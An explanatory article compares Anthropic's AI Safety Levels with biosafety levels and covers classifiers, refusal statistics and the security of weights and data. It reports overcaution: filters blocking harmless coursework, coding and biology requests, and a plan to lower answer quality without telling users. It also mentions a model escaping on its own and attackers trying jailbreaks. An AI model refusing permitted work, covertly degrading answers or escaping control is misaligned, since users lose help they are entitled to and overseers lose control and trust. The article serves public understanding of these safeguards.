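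In version 2.2, Anthropic still made a weaker promise to describe the safeguards for each threshold "as soon as feasible", and at the latest before it trained or deployed a model that reached the threshold. It could therefore leave ASL-4 unspecified until just before a model needed it. Anthropic released no model under the policy that it judged to need ASL-4, and it replaced the policy in February 2026, so the later deadline never arrived.

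## Reading the label as a biosafety containment class

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes its AI Safety Levels as "modeled loosely after" the US government's biosafety levels (BSLs), which set out how to handle dangerous biological materials. In both systems, the precautions get stricter as the number goes up. But Anthropic sells its ASL-3 models to the public under rules it wrote itself, and when it first applied ASL-3, it had not established that the model was hazardous enough to need it. The label can therefore mislead readers who picture an ASL-3 model as something like a germ in a BSL-3 laboratory, a known hazard that staff keep away from the public under rules they did not write.

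It isn't clear how many people read the label this way. Axios and the outlets that followed it read ASL-3 as a degree of risk, not a kind of containment. But the names are very similar, and Anthropic itself has pointed out the similarity. The biosafety levels also stop at four, which may have made the "four-point scale" sound plausible.

### Biosafety levels and risk groups

The US levels come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health first published in 1984. Each level combines working practices, safety equipment and building features. The agencies rank the four levels "by degree of protection provided" to laboratory staff, the environment and the community, so the number describes the precautions.

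| Level | Example of an agent | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless laboratory strains of the bacterium *E. coli* | Open bench, handwashing, lab coats |
| BSL-2 | *Salmonella*, a common cause of food poisoning | Restricted access, and a ventilated cabinet for work that could cause splashes or airborne droplets |
| BSL-3 | The bacterium that causes tuberculosis | A ventilated cabinet for all work with live cultures, air that flows inward, two sets of doors |
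| BSL-4 | Ebola virus | A sealed cabinet or a full-body suit with its own air supply |

According to a North Dakota State University chart, staff at BSL-4 also change their clothes before entering, shower on the way out and decontaminate all material before it leaves. The laboratory is in a separate building or an isolated zone.

Biologists rank the agents themselves on a different scale. The World Health Organization (WHO) and NIH each sorted agents into four risk groups by the hazard they pose to laboratory workers and the community. According to University of Illinois guidance, these groups "correlate with but do not equate to biosafety levels". An agent in the third risk group will often need BSL-3, but the laboratory has to assess the planned work before choosing a level.

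The virus that causes COVID-19 shows why. As WHO pointed out, people ran rapid tests for it outside laboratories, while scientists who isolated the live virus worked under heightened precautions. Tests for the virus's genetic material needed different precautions from either. In American terms, routine diagnostic work called for BSL-2 and growing the virus called for BSL-3. The precautions differed because the work differed in how much live virus people handled and what they did with it. Florida State University makes similar adjustments in its list of agents, raising the level by one for some of them when researchers grow cultures, create airborne particles or produce the agent on a large scale.

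### "BSL-4 virus" and "ASL-3 model"

People who call Ebola a "BSL-4 virus" mean that laboratory work with it normally requires BSL-4 precautions. "ASL-3 model" is the same kind of shorthand, naming a model after the precautions it needs.

Even biosafety specialists blur the two scales. Stanford University's *Biosafety Level Classification* first describes the levels as combinations of practices, facilities and equipment, but then distinguishes them by the risk of disease and the availability of treatments, which is closer to how risk groups work. Anthropic blurred them too when it explained in 2023 where its own levels came from. It wrote that the highest biosafety levels "include specific dangerous pathogens", although a footnote three pages later correctly describes a biosafety level as a specification of safety measures.

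The shorthand is harmless among people who know what it stands for, but it causes trouble when someone draws conclusions from it. Anyone who thought of the COVID-19 virus as simply a "BSL-3 virus" would struggle to explain why people could test themselves for it at home. Similarly, anyone who read ASL-3 as a property of Claude Opus 4 would struggle to explain why Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from its classifiers.

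A high level doesn't prove a high hazard in biology either. North Dakota State University's chart assigns BSL-4 to close relatives of an agent that requires BSL-4 "until data are available to redesignate the level", and to related agents whose risk of transmission is unknown. WHO similarly advises laboratories to treat samples from an unexplained outbreak as infectious until they know more. Anthropic reasoned the same way when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. On this point, a reader who compares the label to how laboratories treat unfamiliar agents will understand it better than one who takes it for a test result.

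Since October 2024, Anthropic has also used two scales. Its Capability Thresholds roughly correspond to risk groups, and its ASL Standards to biosafety levels. The match is loose because a risk group ranks an agent overall, while each threshold concerns one kind of ability. Anthropic's 2023 policy had combined the two scales under a single number.

### The WHO's revision of 2020

By then WHO had already abandoned that kind of pairing. The foreword to its *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) explains that earlier editions classified agents by risk group and laboratories by biosafety level. WHO called this a logical place to start, but wrote that it "led to the misconception" that an agent's risk group "directly corresponds to the biosafety level of a laboratory". The actual risk also depends on the procedure and on the competence of the people doing it.

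The new edition discards both risk groups and biosafety levels (Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published*, 2021). WHO now asks each laboratory to gather information about the agent and the planned work, judge how likely an accident is and how bad it would be, and choose precautions accordingly. All laboratories must meet a set of core requirements. If those don't make the risk acceptable, the laboratory adds heightened control measures, and a small amount of very dangerous work needs maximum containment. WHO also wanted laboratories with limited resources to be able to stop paying for precautions that their work did not need.

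ABSA, an association of biosafety professionals, still uses the old terminology in its *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, which describes the new maximum containment measures as suitable for "biosafety level 4 agents".

The American manual, which Anthropic had in mind, still has four biosafety levels. But CDC describes the core principle of the manual's sixth edition as "protocol-driven risk assessment", meaning that a laboratory bases its risk assessment on the work it plans to do. The American levels are therefore not fixed classes of germ either.

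Anthropic's policy later changed in a similar direction. The company introduced its combined scale almost three years after WHO had dropped its own pairing. It separated abilities from protections in 2024, and in 2026 it stopped specifying numbered levels for future models in favour of arguments about particular risks. Anthropic's reasons concerned AI, but both organisations found that a single scale worked badly because the precautions needed in each case depend on more than one factor.

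### What the comparison gets right

Anthropic defends the analogy on the grounds that protections should grow with the danger. It called this "proportional protection" in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024). In 2023, it had written that it aimed to make more capable models safe to use, not to prohibit them, and that they might also bring greater benefits. Biosafety levels have the same purpose. BSL-4 laboratories allow scientists to study Ebola, while a school's yeast experiment does not need that much containment.

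A laboratory must also have its precautions in place before work starts. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, WHO advises the laboratory to add measures or stop the activity. In 2023, Anthropic similarly promised to pause training or delay a release if its protections fell behind its models. In version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic added that it would delete the weights of a model that needed ASL-3 if it could not secure the model and had no adequate interim measure. That would be like a laboratory destroying a culture it could not store safely. Anthropic expected such a step to be rare.

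In both fields, the danger also depends on the defences available. A laboratory infection is more serious when no vaccine or treatment exists, and work with a pathogen is riskier in a region where the disease does not already circulate. Under the 2023 policy, better defences could move a model down from ASL-3 to ASL-2.

Anthropic objected to the analogy itself because the pathogens that need the strictest precautions already exist, whereas the higher AI Safety Levels were meant for systems that nobody had built. It compared the task to "building the airplane while flying it". This objection applies mainly to ASL-4 and above, and the company's decision in 2026 to stop specifying future levels suggests that the objection was serious.

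A related difficulty affects ASL-3, even though models under it now exist. The level rests on much weaker knowledge of the hazard than the biosafety levels do. Biologists can often estimate how much of an agent it takes to infect half the people exposed to it, and they can study past outbreaks to see how a disease spreads and how many people it kills. Anthropic has no comparable way to measure how much advice from a model it takes to turn a failed attack into a successful one. The closest it had for Claude Opus 4 was the planning trial, which was too imprecise to settle the question.

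### An ASL-3 model is on sale

Laboratories keep dangerous pathogens away from the public, so biosafety levels have no equivalent of the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 to its customers on the day it announced the ASL-3 protections. Someone who takes ASL-3 for a containment class might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had withheld the model from the public, or had broken its own rules by selling it.

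The comparison with biosafety containment fails even though Anthropic does contain the model itself, because the model's answers can be dangerous. The weights stay on computers that Anthropic or a partner company controls, and customers only send text and get text back. WHO explains that a vial of blood containing Ebola virus poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood. But a customer on the other side of the world can get dangerous instructions from a model without ever touching the weights. Anthropic therefore has to control the answers too, and containing the weights doesn't do that.

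The protections also address a different kind of threat. WHO defines biosafety as the prevention of unintentional exposure and accidental release, and biosecurity as the protection of biological materials against theft, misuse and unauthorised access. By these definitions, ASL-3 is much closer to biosecurity, because its measures are directed at people who set out to misuse or steal the model. A biosafety level first protects laboratory staff from accidents such as dropping a flask or pricking a finger. Anthropic's staff run no comparable risk from working near Claude Opus 4, and the ASL-3 measures also guard against theft by some of them.

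A review that WHO cites found that human factors, rather than faulty equipment, caused most of the recent laboratory infections, so training and careful routines make a large difference. Training matters for Anthropic too, but unlike a germ, an attacker who wants a jailbreak will keep changing tactics until one works. Anthropic therefore has to keep testing and repairing its defences for as long as it offers the model.

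### Who sets and checks the rules

A biosafety level may also suggest outside control, which is mostly right for laboratories. CDC stresses that the American manual is "not intended to be a regulatory document", but laws and regulations have sometimes made compliance with it mandatory, as CDC and NIH acknowledged in the 2009 edition. Tennessee State University tells its researchers that federal and state rules govern biological hazards in laboratories, and that many funders require grant recipients to certify compliance. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, including Ebola virus, must register with the federal government and admit its inspectors.

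Laboratories do some of the checking themselves. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a biosafety committee decides whether the containment level, facilities and training are adequate for the proposed work. But the committee uses guidelines from CDC, NIH, WHO and others, so the laboratory does not write the standard it has to meet.

Anthropic wrote its own standard, and its executives decide whether a model and its protections meet it. No outside body assigned ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, so a reader who assumes the label works like a government certificate overestimates its authority.

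A commenter on Anthropic's October 2024 announcement, who did not mention laboratories, objected that this arrangement now made the decision depend on the personal judgment of two executives, and that a chief executive has a strong incentive to release models. Another reader replied that the earlier policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that the executives could only approve or reject a case staff had already made. The commenter withdrew those parts of the criticism but maintained that the new policy relied more on an internal process outsiders could not see.

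The reply was right about the earlier tests, but it does not address the concern about incentives. Under version 2.0, the two executives make "the ultimate determination" whatever staff recommend, and the yearly outside review does not cover whether they decided correctly. The 2026 policy goes further, with a section on external review of the company's Risk Reports. This brings Anthropic somewhat closer to a laboratory's position, although the reviewers still assess the company under a policy it can change.

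### From "containment" to "security"

Protecting the weights comes closest to laboratory containment, and in 2023 Anthropic called it "containment." The policy gave two examples of the risks it was meant to address: a thief might use a stolen model to help make weapons of mass destruction, or a model might escape by itself while the company was using it internally.

Anthropic did not expect the second example, which sounds like a laboratory leak, to happen at ASL-3. It wrote that a model at this level would probably be unable to survive in the outside world or to get past even simple measures against stealing its own weights. It saw a small risk that a stolen copy might later be able to spread as techniques for improving models advanced. Anthropic did not describe ASL-3 as a sealed room with a dangerous AI system trying to get out, even when it used the word "containment".

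In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the term "Containment Measures" with "Security Standards", which protect models from unauthorised access, theft or compromise "by malicious actors". The changelog doesn't mention this change, though it describes the other main ones in some detail. The new name is more accurate for ASL-3, whose security measures are more like a lock on a laboratory freezer and a list of people allowed to open it than a protective suit. But it leaves out the possibility of a model escaping by itself, which the earlier term covered along with theft.

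The text of the 2024 policy contains neither "containment" nor "biosafety", so someone who read only that document would have had little reason to think of a laboratory. But Anthropic kept the comparison in its announcement of the policy, where it described the ASL Standards as "Inspired by Biosafety Levels" and wrote that they begin at ASL-1 "for models that have very basic capabilities". As with the 2023 definitions, the wording most likely to mislead was in the post for a general audience.

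## What the label tells users about refusals and security

The ASL-3 protections cause some extra refusals, mainly in subjects close to weapons, but people who use Claude may take the label to mean that the model refuses more requests of every kind. The ASL-3 Security Standard is about protecting Anthropic's model weights, so the label tells customers little about the safety of their own data. They may still assume that a product built on an ASL-3 model keeps that data secure.

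There is little public evidence that many people make either mistake. Users often complain that Claude refuses harmless requests, but those whose 2026 complaints are described below don't blame ASL-3. Examples of anyone treating ASL-3 as a data-security certificate are hard to find. Both mistakes are easy to make, however, because the protections do include filters and security controls.

### Trained refusals and classifiers

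Anthropic trains models at both levels to refuse harmful requests, so any Claude model can refuse one in its own words. ASL-3 adds the Constitutional Classifiers, which can block an answer the model would otherwise give.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design. One classifier checks what the user writes. Another repeatedly estimates, as the model produces its answer, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops it if the estimate passes a set limit. A lower limit stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones.

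*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that uses less compute. A simple check on the model's internal activity screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which reads the question and answer together. In a test on real traffic, the check sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and about one in 100 of those would have ended in a refusal.

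The classifiers don't make the model itself more likely to refuse requests. Without them, Claude Opus 4 gave harmful responses to simple prohibited requests slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 3.7, an ASL-2 model. Anthropic also has a reason to keep the classifiers narrow, since it argues that people have less incentive to try to bypass filters that affect only a few uses.

### How often the classifiers block harmless requests

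The published rates range from less than one request in 2,000 to almost half of all traffic, depending on the classifier version and what people asked. The last row of the table comes from Cunningham and colleagues, and the other rows come from Sharma and colleagues.

| Classifiers | Traffic or questions | Share blocked or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype for CBRN weapons | Claude.ai traffic | About 44% |
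| Improved version for CBRN weapons | Claude.ai traffic | About 1.74% |
| Version for chemical weapons | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Version for chemical weapons | 1,000 chemistry queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations | 3.4%, on top of the 3.6% the model refused by itself |
| Version for chemical weapons | Chemistry questions from a general knowledge test | 1.50% |
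| Version for chemical weapons | Graduate-level chemistry questions | 26.05% |
| Production system of 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, December 2025 | 0.05% |

The prototype's 44% is a poor guide to the product, because its developers prioritized resistance to attack over everything else. The 0.38 points amount to 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this increase was not statistically significant, so the sample was too small to show that the classifiers had raised the refusal rate at all. None of these tests used the classifiers that protected Claude Opus 4 at launch, which covered biological weapons.

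The 0.05% figure comes from a month in which the new system ran in the background on real traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries and an 87% drop from the original system. But the figure counts every query the system flagged, including any that were harmful. The 87% figure also compares different classifiers on different traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop against that version is about a third. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system's clearer advantages were that it used less compute and resisted attacks better.

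Even when few harmless questions are blocked overall, specialists can also have theirs blocked much more often. In its May 2025 report on the deployment safeguards, Anthropic described a test in which it quickly retrained classifiers to stop newly discovered attacks. The share of harmless graduate-level biology questions they blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because they had begun to block more general biology. Anthropic thought that training on more examples of harmless advanced biology could reduce these mistakes.

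These figures are compatible with a very low overall rate. Suppose one query in 1,000 concerns advanced biology, and the classifiers block a fifth of those queries and nothing else. The overall rate would be 0.02%, and most users would never notice the classifiers, but biologists would have one in five of their advanced questions blocked. Real biologists may have fewer blocked, since exam questions written to be difficult are not typical of their work. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on chemistry questions while blocking attacks equally well, which suggests that some of the errors came from the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry.

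### A blocked biology question

Suppose a student preparing for an exam asks Claude Opus 4 how influenza viruses enter human cells, and the answer breaks off after two sentences.

The label explains part of this. Claude Opus 4 has classifiers that screen for material related to biological weapons, so a harmless question about viruses is more likely to set them off than one about the French Revolution. Anthropic calls such errors "inevitable" in any classifier system. The interruption therefore doesn't show that the question was dangerous or that Anthropic suspects the student of anything.

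But the student can't tell from the label whether the classifiers were responsible. In the test on ordinary chemistry queries, the classifiers added about as many refusals as the model made by itself, so either could have blocked the answer. How the answer fails is a better clue. An answer that stops partway suggests a classifier, while a polite explanation in Claude's own words suggests a trained refusal. A chemistry student with the same problem in May 2025 would have had even less reason to blame ASL-3, because the classifiers did not yet cover chemical weapons.

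The student also can't infer that every ASL-3 model would block the question. Anthropic keeps retraining the classifiers, and the ASL-3 Deployment Standard sets no maximum for false positives, which are harmless requests blocked by mistake. Two models can therefore meet the same Standard even if one blocks far more harmless coursework questions than the other.

Blocking coursework is a mistake under Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic gives college chemistry homework as an example of something Claude should help with, and it has promised to use feedback on false positives to improve the classifiers. Its exemptions are for organisations it has vetted, so a university laboratory might qualify for one, but a student with a personal account probably would not.

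### Complaints about refusals in 2026

Some of the refusals users complain about are unrelated to weapons. In April 2026, a user of the programming tool Cursor reported in *Claude opus 4.7* (2026) that Anthropic was blocking requests as simple as changing a setting from true to false or writing "Hello, world!". Another user reported in *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* that every request was blocked. SC Media reported similar complaints about ordinary software work, structural biology and cybersecurity teaching materials, and traced them to an updated classifier for Anthropic's usage rules.

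The notices these programmers saw mentioned the Usage Policy, which covers many subjects besides weapons. They didn't identify which filter was responsible, but a CBRN classifier that works as intended shouldn't block "Hello, world!".

Other complaints are about the model's own behaviour. A writer for Android Authority found that Claude often saw bad intent in harmless questions, and polled readers on whether they had noticed it pushing back harder. The poll drew 631 votes, but people annoyed by refusals are more likely to answer a poll about them. The forum threads have a similar limitation, since people rarely start a thread to report that Claude answered normally. These examples show that some users had real trouble, but we can't use them to estimate how common it was.

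The complaints about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, are the clearest evidence that users can encounter filters well beyond ASL-3. According to Mint, when a user raised a sensitive subject such as biological weapons or cybersecurity, Fable 5 showed a notification and passed the conversation to an earlier, less capable Claude model. Anthropic also made the model's answers about advanced AI development less useful.

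Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its release led to a downgrade to the weaker model. Soon afterwards the same question received a normal answer. The article attributes the strict filters to the risk of hacking. Anthropic had built Fable 5 on Claude Mythos, the model it withheld in April, and without safeguards Fable 5 had the same hacking ability.

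That explains why Anthropic filtered cybersecurity requests, but not why it blocked a basic biology question, which probably set off the biology filter. ASL-3 covers biological weapons, but the Standard doesn't require Anthropic to block questions about what a protein is. Under the 2026 policy, the ASL-3 protections are a minimum, so Anthropic can make its filters stricter or apply them to more subjects without changing the label.

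The filter on AI development had less to do with ASL-3. Fortune (2026) reported two reasons for it: Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use its models to create competing AI systems, and the company did not want to help foreign adversaries improve their AI. Neither reason concerns help with CBRN weapons.

This filter also caused most of the anger, because Anthropic had planned to lower the quality of answers without telling the user. Critics worried that researchers could no longer test the model reliably. Anthropic said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and release them sooner, with very few false positives, whereas visible ones took longer to make robust (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic apologised within days and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, as requests about hacking and biology already did. Willison welcomed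 this but thought dropping the restriction altogether would be much better.

A fallback is also milder than a refusal, since the user may still get an answer from the older model. Users can't tell from an ASL-3 label which of the two will happen when a filter flags their request.

### Protecting weights and protecting customers' data

The ASL-3 Security Standard addresses the theft of a model, not the safety of customers' documents and conversations. A thief who copied the weights would have the model, but not the files customers sent to it.

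Anthropic's report on the ASL-3 protections describes the protection of weights as only one part of a security programme that also covers customer data. The report also lists certifications that customers look for, including SOC 2 Type 2 (an outside auditor's report on how well a company's controls worked over a period of time) and ISO 27001 (an international standard for managing information security). Anthropic cites them as evidence that its security follows established industry practice, which the ASL-3 Standard requires. Anthropic itself decides whether it meets the ASL-3 Standard, whereas certifications like these depend on outside audits, but a reader could easily mistake ASL-3 for another such certification.

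Some ASL-3 controls probably help customers too. Allowing only approved software on employees' devices makes it harder for an intruder to use a stolen laptop to reach anything valuable, including customer data. Other controls are useful only for weights. Limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems work because the weights are so large that copying them takes a long time, which gives Anthropic a chance to notice the theft. Under a hypothetical limit of 10 gigabytes a day, copying 1,000 gigabytes of weights would take 100 days, but copying a customer's one-gigabyte archive would take less than two and a half hours.

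Anthropic's promises about customer data are separate from its ASL Standards. *Claude enterprise solutions* states that the company does not train its models on business customers' prompts, data or results by default. *Claude Enterprise* refers customers to published commitments on what data the company keeps and for how long, its certifications, and the other companies that process data for it. These pages are for businesses, so someone with a personal account would need to check that account's terms.

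Stronger protection against misuse can mean that Anthropic keeps more customer data, so stricter safeguards don't necessarily give users more privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to retain data for 30 days because it can detect some kinds of misuse only by comparing activity across many sessions and accounts. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models on those terms.

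In September 2026, Anthropic announced an arrangement that will let businesses keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts, under their encryption keys. Automated systems will still look for signs of misuse, but they will send any warnings to the customer's staff for review. Until the arrangement is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 without Anthropic retaining their data.

Eight members of a financial-industry security group helped Anthropic work out what a large bank would need from this arrangement. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they wanted to know who holds the data and the encryption keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look. A customer can't answer any of these questions from an ASL-3 label.
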